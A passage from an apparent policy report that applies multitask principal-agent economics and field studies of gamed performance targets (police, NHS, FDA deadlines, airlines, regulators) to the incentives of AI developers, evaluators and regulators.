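Developers also have legal duties that no bonus reflects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how much weight to give each. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board,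 while the founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. According to the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, the company agreed with two state attorneys general when it restructured that directors would consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. This prevents directors from trading safety against revenue in those decisions, but they still judge what the mission requires. The agreement also doesn't bind the engineers who hold the shares.

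### What governments and evaluators reward

Legislators often give officials several aims. Under Article 1, the EU's AI Act is meant to improve the internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and support innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Some laws also require regulators to consider economic growth when they act. Section 108 of Britain's Deregulation Act 2015 places this "growth duty" on regulators that ministers specify, so it does not apply to the AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator.

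Deadlines are easier to check than aims like these. Anyone can see whether officials met the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day deadline or kept to the 30-day window for the voluntary American review of new models, but few people can see how carefully they worked. This may push officials towards speed, and the British institute's need for access may give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, though both points are inferences.

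Some evaluators earn fees. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. NPR reported that Accenture, which is placing evaluators inside Anthropic, also works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. METR refuses such payments but depends on developers for access. An evaluator may also attract attention and donors by publishing a striking result.

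Evaluators now have more to gain, because the White House wants the AI industry to police itself and someone must check its work. Curi reports that organisations are competing to become the evaluators everyone accepts, and that some officials and executives consider the existing groups too close to AI companies. Her article mentions no numerical target for any evaluator. Fees, access and attention plausibly influence evaluators, but how strongly they affect any particular evaluation is unknown.

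### Effort moves to what people measure and pay for

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work and pay for it. Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of what the test covered. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers.

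The model can be applied to Larkfield, the invented company about to release a model. Its release team divides its effort between speed, t₁, and safety checks, t₂. Larkfield can count what the team ships, with some error, but it can't measure how good the checks are. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate α for measured speed. The team works faster until the bonus for a little more speed equals the cost of the extra effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if the team still does some safety work, the best bonus rate for Larkfield is

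α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more speed and a little more safety are worth to Larkfield. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how steeply the cost of each kind of effort rises, and C₁₂ is how much the cost of extra work on one task rises with work on the other. In the denominator, r is how much the team dislikes uncertain pay, and σ² is the size of the measurement error.

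Suppose the team does not mind risk, so r = 0 and the denominator is 1. If speed and safety are equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1) and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus rate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Larkfield should pay the team half of what extra speed is worth, because the bonus also draws effort away from safety. If safety is worth twice as much as speed, the best rate is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, even if Larkfield can measure speed perfectly.

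The effect reverses when one task makes the other easier. A tool that tests each change automatically might let the team both ship faster and find more faults. C₁₂ is then negative, and if C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5, the best rate for equally valuable tasks rises to 1.5. Whether paying for speed harms safety therefore depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same hours.

The paper's strongest result concerns a home builder whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If a house built without any attention to detail is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

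The proof relies on people being willing to do some work without a bonus. Suppose the builder will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and divide the time as the owner asks. If the value of the job is the hours spent on detail multiplied by the hours spent on punctuality, an even split produces 4 × 4 = 16. Now suppose the owner adds a bonus for punctuality. The builder may work ten hours, but all ten go to punctuality because only those hours earn extra money, and the value falls to 0 × 10 = 0.

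Employers can restrict the competing activity instead of changing the pay. If Larkfield cannot release a model until the checks are complete, skipping them becomes less attractive, and nobody has to score them. This works only if somebody can tell whether the checks are complete, which may be nearly as hard as measuring their quality.

Another remedy is to divide tasks between jobs by how easily they can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the others in a second job with weak ones. OpenAI's payments for security flaws fit the advice on easily measured tasks, since engineers can verify a flaw by reproducing it. Its equity awards fit the advice on other tasks less well, because a safety researcher and a product manager who both hold shares have a common interest in the share price even though their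 jobs are separate.

The authors think their model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, such as commissions. It is less suited to founders who hold shares for a decade. Careless work has more time to damage the company's value over that period, so equity may distort effort less than a quarterly bonus for shipping would.

### How much a distorted measure can achieve

A measure can include safety but give it too little weight. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion, which is their failure to match the goal, and their risk, which comes from error and luck in the measurement. A simple version of the problem shows how much harm distortion does.

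The vector a lists the agent's effort on each task, such as (speed, safety). The vector f lists how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the goal, and g lists how much it adds to the measure. The value produced is f·a, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The agent receives a fixed salary plus b for each point on the measure, so its variable pay is b(g·a). Effort costs the agent ½|a|², where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit on a task costs more than the last. The agent does not mind risk.

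The agent chooses the effort a that maximises b(g·a) − ½|a|², where b is the bonus rate and g is how much each kind of effort raises the measure. The solution is a = bg, so the agent divides effort in proportion to how much each kind raises the measure. A higher bonus rate increases total effort without changing this mix.

The surplus is the value produced minus the cost of effort. Putting a = bg into it gives

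b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

The total surplus is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). The principal wants the largest surplus because it can adjust the fixed salary to keep the gain.

With a perfect measure, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². Dividing the surplus under the real measure by this amount gives the share that the best contract keeps:

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

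Here θ is the angle between f and g, and cos θ = (f·g)/(|f||g|) is the congruence of the measure with the goal. A measure with a congruence of 1 rewards exactly the right mix of work, and one with a congruence of 0 is useless for incentives. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the congruence unchanged, and the principal can keep the incentives the same by paying a tenth as much per point.

Suppose the public values speed and safety equally, so f = (1, 1). Larkfield judges its staff by a measure that gives speed full weight and safety a fifth as much, g = (1, 0.2). The auditor judges its work by the reverse, g = (0.2, 1). For Larkfield's measure, f·g is 1.2, |f| is √2 and |g| is √1.04, so its congruence with the public's goal is 1.2/(√2 × √1.04) = 0.83. The auditor's measure has the same congruence with that goal. The dot product of the two measures is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so their congruence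 with each other is only 0.4/1.04 = 0.38.

| Measure used to reward one team | Effort on speed | Effort on safety | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's | 1.15 | 0.23 | 69% |
| Auditor's | 0.23 | 1.15 | 69% |
| Both, with equal weight | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Using either measure alone keeps 69% of the attainable surplus, but Larkfield's produces less than a quarter of the ideal safety effort. Each organisation would also rate the other's work poorly. On the auditor's measure, the effort that Larkfield rewards scores 0.46, compared with 1.2 for the effort that the auditor rewards. Each could sincerely claim to serve the public and accuse the other of neglecting it.

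Adding the measures gives (1.2, 1.2), which points in the same direction as the goal. Two distorted measures can therefore make a good one if their distortions offset each other and somebody applies both to the same team. Judging Larkfield's staff by one and the auditor's staff by the other does not have this effect.

These results depend on f, and people disagree about f. If safety deserves three times the weight of speed, the auditor's measure has a congruence of 0.99 and Larkfield's falls to 0.50. People who disagree about which metric is distorted may therefore be disagreeing about what the public wants, which the formula cannot settle.

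The calculation also treats the two tasks as independent. Suppose instead that they compete, so the cost of effort includes an extra term, 0.5 × speed × safety. Under Larkfield's measure, when the team puts effort b into speed, each unit of safety work costs at least 0.5b but earns a bonus of only 0.2b. The team therefore does no safety work, even though the measure gives it some weight.

Baker considers noise as well as distortion. If the agent dislikes risk, the share of the attainable surplus that the best contract keeps becomes cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²). An estimate made years later of all the good and harm a product did would be perfectly congruent, with g = (1, 1), but very noisy. With rσ² = 4, the best contract keeps only 2/(2 + 4) = 33% of the surplus, less than half of what Larkfield's distorted measure achieves without noise. Managers who reward punctual releases may know that punctuality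 is not what matters most, but use it because they can measure it.

### Several principals and one agent

Larkfield's team faces investors who want sales, a regulator that wants safe behaviour, and customers who want a product that doesn't refuse their requests. Economists call this common agency, where several principals try to influence one agent and each sets its own rewards. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) give the example of a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and the finance vice-president. They also mention a common complaint that government agencies pursue narrow legal mandates at the expense of other regulators' goals. In such cases, they write, the principals could gain by cooperating.

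The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1996 that principals who set their rewards separately can give an agent weaker incentives than they would if they set them jointly. To see why, suppose investors value only a team's speed and a regulator values only its safety work, each at 1 per unit. Effort on each task costs the team half the square of that effort. Both principals see noisy measures of both tasks, and k is the team's dislike of risk multiplied by the noise. If the total bonus rate on a task is b, the team puts in effort b and bears a risk cost of ½kb².

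If the principals act together, they choose the rate b for each task that maximises b − ½b² − ½kb². This rate is 1/(1 + k), or one half when k = 1.

When the principals act separately, each considers only its own gain and what it must pay to keep the team willing to work. For speed, let p be the investors' bonus rate and q the regulator's, so that b = p + q.

1. The investors choose p to maximise their gain plus the team's, b + qb − ½b² − ½kb². This gives p = 1 − kb.
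2. The regulator gains nothing from speed, but the investors' bonus is part of the team's income. It chooses q to maximise pb − ½b² − ½kb², which gives q = −kb.
3. Adding the two rates gives b = 1 − 2kb, so b = 1/(1 + 2k).

With k = 1, the investors pay 2/3 for each unit of speed, the regulator takes away 1/3, and the team keeps 1/3. For safety, the roles are reversed. Effort on each task is a third lower than if the investors and the regulator had cooperated, and the total surplus falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

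The regulator in this example penalises speed slightly, although it does not object to speed itself. The penalty protects the team from some of the luck in the investors' bonus, so the team will accept a smaller fixed payment. The investors bear most of the loss from slower work. Real principals seldom write such penalties into a contract, but a regulator that demands new paperwork for every release has a similar effect, as do investors who sell their shares when safety tests delay a product.

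Removing one of the principals could make matters worse. If only the investors set rewards, they do best for themselves by rewarding speed at a rate of one half and safety not at all. The total surplus across both tasks is then 0.25, compared with 0.44 when two principals set rewards without coordinating.

The weakening also disappears when k = 0. Each principal then pays the full value of the task it cares about, and the team does the ideal amount of both. In *Common Agency and Coordination*, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman prove more generally that the agent takes an efficient action if everyone has complete information and each principal's offers reflect what the outcomes are worth to it. Whether common agency is harmful in AI oversight therefore depends a great deal on how well outsiders can observe safety work. A regulator with better measurements can use stronger incentives and has less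 reason to undercut anyone else's.

Even principals who want the same thing from an agent can do too little to encourage it. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (2011) points out that shareholders and other stakeholders all benefit from a manager's work, but each would rather let the others pay for the incentives. Similarly, two governments that both want a thorough test of the same model may each wait for the other to fund it. *Incentives in Common Agency*, however, proposes contingent monitoring, in which principals monitor only under certain conditions. This can lead the principals to coordinate and the agent to see its tasks as complementary. The result holds only if the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as it gets richer, which would be difficult to check for a person and has no obvious meaning for a company.

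### What the models leave out

The goal in the congruence calculation is a simple sum, so enough speed can make up for any lack of safety. This is reasonable for small faults that engineers can fix quickly, but it poorly describes a model that attacks a hospital's computers. The home-builder example is closer to such cases because a missing part makes the whole job worthless.

The calculations also treat an organisation as one person with one set of preferences. But a developer has engineers who want to publish, salespeople who want to sell and safety staff who want more time. Larkfield's measures determine which of them gets a bonus, but who wins an argument also depends on rank and on who has the right to stop a release.

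Professional norms are missing too. Many people do careful work because they would be ashamed not to, or because they believe in its purpose. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring did so although no known bonus rewarded it. Their warning shows that such motives exist, and the reply they received shows that they may achieve little without authority. Anthropic's values statement appeals to a shared mission so that staff are not "pulled in multiple directions by competing goals", as Fortune (2026) reported. The company also pays some staff base salaries of more than $400,000. According to Mint, its founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. These pledges weaken the case that the founders want the money for themselves, but they still have an interest in a high share price because more valuable shares make a larger gift.

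Norms can change the theory's advice as well as its predictions. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who enjoy some work, but treat that enjoyment as fixed. If a bonus for speed makes staff think management no longer cares about safety, they may do less unpaid checking than the model predicts. A bonus for safety could have the opposite effect by showing that management does care, even if the measure behind it is crude.

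Reputation can act as a reward even though it is not written into contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of developers, praised Anthropic's detailed safety framework but urged it to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. The index cannot fine anyone, but it may influence customers, recruits and legislators, so a developer that cares about its standing has a reason to respond. The developer could do so by improving the document that the index examines rather than the work behind it, so the problem of congruence also applies to reputation.

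An evaluator's need to protect its reputation may conflict with its client's wishes, since officials who doubt its independence may choose another evaluator for the next assignment. The strength of this pressure depends partly on whether the evaluator's reports are published, because it earns little public credit for thorough work that only the developer reads.

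## What field studies of conflicting performance measures find

The multitask model predicts that people neglect unmeasured work when an employer rewards them for something it can count. Researchers have looked for this and related effects in police forces, hospitals, a drug regulator, airlines and factories. In most of these studies, a government or company had already chosen the measures, so the researchers could not assign them at random and had to rule out other explanations as best they could.

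### A police target and two youth justice targets

In 2002 the British government introduced a target for "offences brought to justice" in England and Wales. An offence counted if it ended in a formal outcome, such as a charge, a caution, a reprimand or a penalty notice. Only about 5% of recorded crimes led to a conviction, and the government wanted to raise the number of formal outcomes from about 1.03 million to 1.25 million a year by 2007/08. A reprimand for a 12-year-old who broke a window counted the same as a charge against a burglar.

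The police met the target a year early. *Target practice*, an article on how the target affected children, puts the total for the year to June 2007 at 1.434 million, about 40% more than in 2002. Meanwhile, the Youth Justice Board, which oversees youth justice in England and Wales, had a target to cut the number of children in custody by 10% in the three years from April 2005. The number rose by 10% to 2,942, 22% above the target.

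The police therefore succeeded on their measure while the Board failed on its measure, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Courts decide who goes into custody, and they seldom lock up a child for breaking a window. The police target could still have raised custody numbers later if courts gave harsher sentences to children who already had a record.

There is more evidence about first-time entrants, children aged 10 to 17 who receive their first reprimand, warning, caution or conviction. In *An analysis of trends in first time entrants to the youth justice system*, a study for the Ministry of Justice, Sutherland, Disley and colleagues (2017) examined police records of 757,231 of these children. The annual number of first-time entrants peaked at 110,784 in 2006/07 and then fell by 81%, to 20,544 in 2014/15.

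Sutherland and colleagues conclude that changes in policing were probably the main cause of both the rise and the fall. Children tend to commit minor offences in public places, where the police can easily detect them, so pursuing these offences was a quick way to raise the total. Arrests of children rose and fell at about the same time as first-time entrants. The number of first-time entrants equalled 21% of arrests in 2003/04, 32% in 2007/08 and 23% by 2010–12, which suggests that the police also changed how they dealt with the children they arrested. By 2012/13, first-time entrants were older on average than those of 2003/04 and had committed more serious offences.

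The timing does not quite fit this explanation, because the quarterly number peaked between April and June 2007, before the government refocused the police target on serious offences in April 2008. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that some forces may have anticipated the change. They found no detailed study of how forces pursued the target, and they had no comparison group of forces without it. Forces also behaved very differently while the target applied. In 2004, Northumbria had 305 first-time entrants per 100,000 inhabitants and Northamptonshire had 71. By 2012, Northumbria had 53 and Northamptonshire had 59.

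The government adopted a national target to reduce first-time entrants in 2008, at about the time it revised the police target. The two targets therefore overlapped only briefly, if at all, in their most conflicting forms. Youth justice professionals had seen the conflict earlier in their work. Children & Young People Now's *Government defends justice target despite service criticism* reports their complaint that the police were picking on children to raise their numbers, while the minister for criminal justice, Baroness Scotland, called the police target a success. The Home Office shared the concern about arrests for minor crimes, but the minister said the target was not to blame.

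Penalty notices gave the police a way to satisfy both measures. From 2004 they could issue one to a 16- or 17-year-old for minor disorder. The notice counted as an offence brought to justice but did not make the recipient a first-time entrant. The numbers of penalty notices and first-time entrants nevertheless rose and fell together, so the police were not simply issuing notices in place of sanctions that create first-time entrants.

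The police can lower the number of first-time entrants by dealing with more children informally, so an 81% fall in that number does not mean that children committed 81% less crime. Dealing with children informally may still be good for them, since Sutherland and colleagues cite some evidence that formal contact with the justice system makes later offending more likely.

### Hospital waits and ambulance response times

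English health policy in the 2000s also relied heavily on targets. Ambulance services had eight minutes to reach the most urgent calls, and hospital emergency departments had a four-hour limit on waits.

These two targets can conflict when ambulances bring patients to a hospital. Suppose a full emergency department starts its four-hour clock only when its staff take over a patient from the ambulance crew. The hospital can protect its figure by leaving the patient in the ambulance, but then the crew cannot answer another call. If ten ambulances each wait an extra 30 minutes, the ambulance service loses five hours of crew time. The hospital's figure improves while the ambulance service's gets worse, and officials would need to record how long each handover took to see why.

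Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, described the English system as targets combined with "an element of terror". They argued that it assumed that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that measurement problems and gaming (improving a reported figure without improving the service behind it) do not matter. They compared the system to the Soviet regime, which also succeeded at first.

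Wales had broadly similar funding and goals to England but held hospitals to account differently, so researchers could compare the two countries. By 2002, hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to LSE, the university where Bevan continued this research. His colleagues at the Commission for Health Improvement, a health inspectorate, also found signs that English hospitals and ambulance services had gamed their ratings.

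Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. James Gubb, arguing the other side, thought the focus on targets had led the health service to ignore underlying problems that mattered to patients. Both could be right. If the recorded average wait fell by ten weeks and gaming accounted for three, patients would still wait seven weeks less, but they might have lost something that nobody measured.

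The figures alone do not show how much of the improvement was real. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, once gaming is possible, neither the government nor the public can tell whether a met target means that all is well or that staff neglected unmeasured work, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or misreported the figures. The article adds that there are no usable data on the clinical quality of much of health care, which is where neglect would be hardest to notice. The comparison with Wales helps to show that the English system changed reported waiting times, but it covers only two countries, which may have differed in other ways.

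### Deadlines for reviewing new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. For decades critics complained that it was too slow. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began to pay fees that funded more FDA staff, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines: six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months, later reduced to 10, for most others. It had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

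Anyone can see a missed deadline immediately, but a dangerous side effect may take years to appear. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) therefore tested their expectation that FDA staff would approve many drugs just before the deadline and that those drugs would have more safety problems later.

To test the first prediction, they studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in month six was about eight times the rate in month four and nearly twelve times the rate in month eight. Before the deadlines existed, the rate was lower in month six than in month four or month eight. For other drugs, the rate peaked in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and in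 month 10 after the deadline moved to 10 months. Few alternative explanations would account for a peak that moves with the deadline.

The second prediction is much more controversial. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first tested it in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a label.

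The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then acknowledged errors, including four or five missing warnings, but said the FDA's records had errors too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

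These figures do not fit Throckmorton's description, because only 28% of the drugs fall into the group near a deadline. The two sides may have timed reviews differently. Carpenter, for example, measures from the date a company first submits a drug, and a drug can go through more than one round of review.

These choices matter because there were few problems. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Suppose four of the 13 turned out not to have been near a deadline. The rates would then be 9 of 84 (11%) and 15 of 230 (7%), and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 4.

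The 2012 study used a longer sample of 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each drug treats, how new the treatment was and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These figures are odds ratios, although the article describes them as differences in probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 5% of other drugs receive a warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 implies that about 15% of drugs approved near a deadline do, which is 2.9 times as many.

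Carpenter and colleagues also propose an explanation based on records of the FDA's advisory committees. They suggest that deadlines cut short the final discussions, when officials and the company decide what the label should tell doctors about a drug's risks. If so, the FDA may have been correct to approve the drugs but approved them with the wrong warnings.

The same pattern could appear even if rushing did no harm, because reviewers might approve simple drugs early and spend longer on doubtful ones, which then reach the deadline and later cause problems. But the comparison group includes drugs the FDA approved after the deadline, and many of those were presumably difficult too.

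In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study and reported that it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the result). With cleaned data and additional variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli had an interest in the answer because he was an economist at the FDA, but that does not make the analysis wrong, and Carpenter also had an interest in defending his own finding.

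The deadlines' effect on when the FDA approved drugs is well established, but the evidence that they made its decisions less safe is suggestive at best. Even if the safety effect is real, the deadlines could have done more good than harm, because patients also suffer when an effective drug arrives a year late. Carpenter and colleagues accept this possibility.

### Simulated organisations with many goals

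The remaining studies examine competing goals within one organisation. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, used computer simulations of organisations pursuing many goals at once. They found that having many weakly correlated measures creates difficulties even for simple organisations. They also tested whether managers do better by attending to a few goals at a time than by weighing all of them.

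An example much simpler than their model shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an organisation has five measures, and each proposed change raises or lowers each measure by one point, with equal probability and independently of the others. The managers could use any of three rules to decide which changes to adopt.

| Adopt a change if ... | Share of changes adopted | Average total gain per proposal | Chance that an adopted change lowers a given measure |
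|---|---|---|---|
| every measure rises | 3% | 0.16 points | 0% |
| this month's chosen measure rises | 50% | 0.50 points | 40% |
| the total of all five rises | 50% | 0.94 points | 31% |

If a drop in any measure blocks a change, only one change in 32 passes, so the organisation hardly changes. Choosing one measure each month makes progress three times as fast, but the other four are as likely to fall as to rise whenever the managers adopt a change. (The 40% in the table is an average over all five measures.) Adding up the measures produces the largest gain, but it requires everyone to agree that a point on one measure is worth a point on another, which is usually what they disagree about.

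The veto looks better if one of the measures is the chance of a disaster. The trouble comes from giving every measure a veto. If only safety had one, and the total of the other four measures decided the rest, an organisation could still adopt a good number of changes.

### Safety and profit in airlines

*Safe or Profitable?* (Gaba and Greve, 2019) examines how airlines that fall short on both safety and profit decide whether to change the mix of aircraft in their fleets after an accident. Replacing a type of aircraft that seems less safe is expensive, so one might expect struggling airlines to put it off.

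After accidents, airlines with low profits changed their fleets more than airlines with high profits, according to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*. Gaba and Greve suggest that a struggling airline worries about its survival and sells the aircraft that might threaten it, while a profitable airline can absorb the damage from an accident and feels less pressure to act.

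Selling aircraft is only one part of safety. Greve and Gaba (2019) warned in *Why Struggling Airlines Spend More on Safety*, an article for managers, that when profits are low and pay rises are scarce, the temptation to cut corners may cancel out the benefits of a better fleet. An airline could therefore score well on their measure while its crews rush the checks before take-off.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University counted accidents in the records of all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007, as Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) reported. Accidents were more common when airlines were close to their profit targets than when they were well below or well above them. Madsen suggests that managers may unconsciously pay less attention to safety when a profit target is within reach.

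Both studies suggest that an airline in financial trouble is not necessarily the most careless. Their findings are harder to reconcile for very profitable airlines, which changed their fleets least in one study but had fewer accidents than airlines near their targets in the other. Both findings could be true if rich airlines already own newer aircraft and so have less to replace. Accidents at large airlines are rare, so a few crashes could affect the pattern Madsen found.

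### Several objectives in French factories

Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, used data on French manufacturers that recorded both the objectives each firm pursued and how well it performed on them. Such data are unusual, because researchers often have to guess a firm's objectives from its results. For most objectives, their evidence supported the idea that a firm does better on a measure when it makes that measure an objective, and worse as it adds other objectives.

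Firms choose their own objectives, which makes it harder to tell whether those objectives caused their results. A firm might add several objectives because its results were already poor. A manager who expects quality to improve anyway might make it an objective and get credit for the improvement.

Extra objectives hurt some firms more than others, depending on how they organised their work. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* reports that firms whose staff often coordinated face to face, or that paid for performance, coped better, while firms that relied on information technology to coordinate fared worse. It recommends combining social and commercial goals in one unit when a single activity serves both, and separating them when they need different activities and skills.

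It is less clear whether each manager should have a single objective. Strategic Management Society's *Moving from purpose to objectives to performance* describes a newer simulation that compares firms that divide objectives among their managers with firms whose managers all pursue every objective. Conventional advice favours dividing objectives because people have limited attention. The researchers looked for conditions in which sharing them works better, a benefit they call the "common purpose advantage". A manager with only one objective has little reason to notice when pursuing it harms a colleague's objective.

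### Regulators with more than one mission

Legislators often give regulators duties besides regulation. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, commentators blamed the Minerals Management Service, which policed safety on offshore rigs and also collected the government's revenue from them. They similarly criticized the US Federal Reserve after the financial crisis and Japan's nuclear regulator after the Fukushima disaster. The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail* names these as the three cases in a book by the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan.

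In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan disputes the idea that competing missions explain these failures. He combines a statistical analysis of agencies with a detailed case study. The statistical analysis matters because three disasters are a poor sample. Suppose that 60% of regulators have more than one mission and that this has no effect on their work. The chance that three failed regulators would all have several missions is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Testing whether the missions matter also requires looking at regulators that combined missions and avoided disaster, and at those that had one mission and failed.

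*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) starts from the widespread view that having several mandates impedes an agency's performance, and uses data on a broad set of US federal agencies to examine how. The remedy depends on the cause. A separate safety agency might help if staff neglect safety because their managers prefer revenue, but dividing the agency would not fix poor performance caused by difficult work or political interference.

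Separation also has a drawback, as the English police case shows. Two agencies with one mission each can still work against each other, and no manager has authority over both, whereas in an agency with two missions at least one person has to face the choice between them.

### Gaming, shifting attention and better results

Gaming seems most likely where staff can easily raise a number without doing the work it stands for. Police forces could find children who had committed minor offences much more easily than solve burglaries, and hospitals could change what they reported. The FDA had no such shortcut, because it either decided by the deadline or missed it. Its staff met the target honestly, and any harm came from what they had less time to do, which an investigator looking only for dishonesty would have missed.

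In England, the damage was harder to correct because the police gained from each formal outcome while a separate organisation, the youth justice services, dealt with the child afterwards. In an airline or a factory, the same management receives the gains and bears the losses, at least for harm that affects the company. This may be why the studies of single organisations found shifts in attention and moderate losses in performance rather than gaming. The researchers also measured different things, and none of the airline researchers looked for false records.

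Organisations often turned to a neglected goal only after something had gone wrong. Airlines changed their fleets after accidents, and the British government narrowed the police target after years of complaints about its effect on children. The FDA relaxed its rules on meeting deadlines in early 2008, at about the time the first study appeared. Dealing with one goal at a time can work if the neglected one deteriorates slowly and somebody notices, but it works badly for preventing disasters, because the first clear sign of neglect may be a disaster.

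Measures and the rewards attached to them improved results in some cases. Reported hospital waits in England fell, and actual waits probably did too. FDA reviews became faster. The French manufacturers generally did better on whatever they made an objective. An overseer who abandons targets because people game them may lose such gains, as the longer waits in Wales suggest.

### How far the findings apply to AI oversight

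An office that ministers judge by the number of AI evaluations it completes has a reason to choose quick ones, just as the police target gave officers a reason to choose minor offences. Police can look for easier suspects among thousands of people. An office that oversees only half a dozen companies cannot find easier companies, but it can choose easier questions. For example, it could run a standard set of biology problems instead of spending a month trying to defeat a model's safeguards. As with the police, the total would rise, and only someone who knew what each evaluation involved would notice that the work had become easier.

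The comparison of England and Wales would be hard to repeat with AI. It worked because each country treated its own patients under its own system. American, British and European officials oversee AI in different ways, but developers often release the same model in all three places. If that model caused less harm than its predecessor, comparing the countries would not show which government's approach was responsible. Researchers could compare the governments' tests, but that would measure the oversight rather than its effect on safety.

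Drug review resembles AI evaluation most closely, since outside experts examine a company's product under time pressure before its release, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's Astra model. But a drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it, while most AI evaluators cannot block a release. If they run out of time, the developer can release the model anyway, so a rushed evaluation is more likely to omit a finding than to produce a mistaken approval. A study that looked only at what evaluators had approved would not detect these omissions.

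To repeat Carpenter's comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 15% and 5%, researchers would also need about 140 models in each group. If the leading developers together released 30 major models a year, half of them under severe time pressure, this would take more than nine years. By then the models, the tests and the meaning of a severe problem would all have changed.

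To study deadlines in AI more quickly, an evaluator could test the same model for another month after its release and count the problems that the short evaluation missed. Each model would serve as its own comparison, which removes the problem of difficult products taking longer. The developer would have to keep that exact version available, and the method would reveal only the problems that testing can find.

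The airline findings can at best suggest hypotheses about AI developers. An airline loses passengers after a crash, and the fear of losing more gives a financially weak airline a reason to improve safety. An AI developer in financial trouble might be less careful, because people who are not its customers may suffer much of the harm from its model. Madsen's result suggests that developers might instead be least attentive to safety when they are just about to meet a revenue target. There are too few large developers for a statistical test of either idea to have much chance of success, but an investigator with access to internal records could check whether a company shortened its safety tests near the end of a quarter.

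Obloj and Sengul's finding probably holds in a weak form at AI companies, because people there also have limited time. The size of the effect may differ, though. A factory can measure its output and defects every week by methods that stay much the same for years, so managers soon learn how much a new objective hurts their other results. A developer may not learn that it neglected safety until long after the release, and it may have changed its tests in the meantime.

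Carrigan's argument applies especially strongly to AI because AI has had so few serious incidents. If a model causes a disaster in a country where one office both promotes and regulates AI, commentators will quickly blame that arrangement. Yet every official who applies the EU's AI Act already serves more than one goal. If investigators can see the records, one disaster could show how that office made its decisions, but not that officials elsewhere would do better with a single mission.

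## How a test finding fails to become a decision

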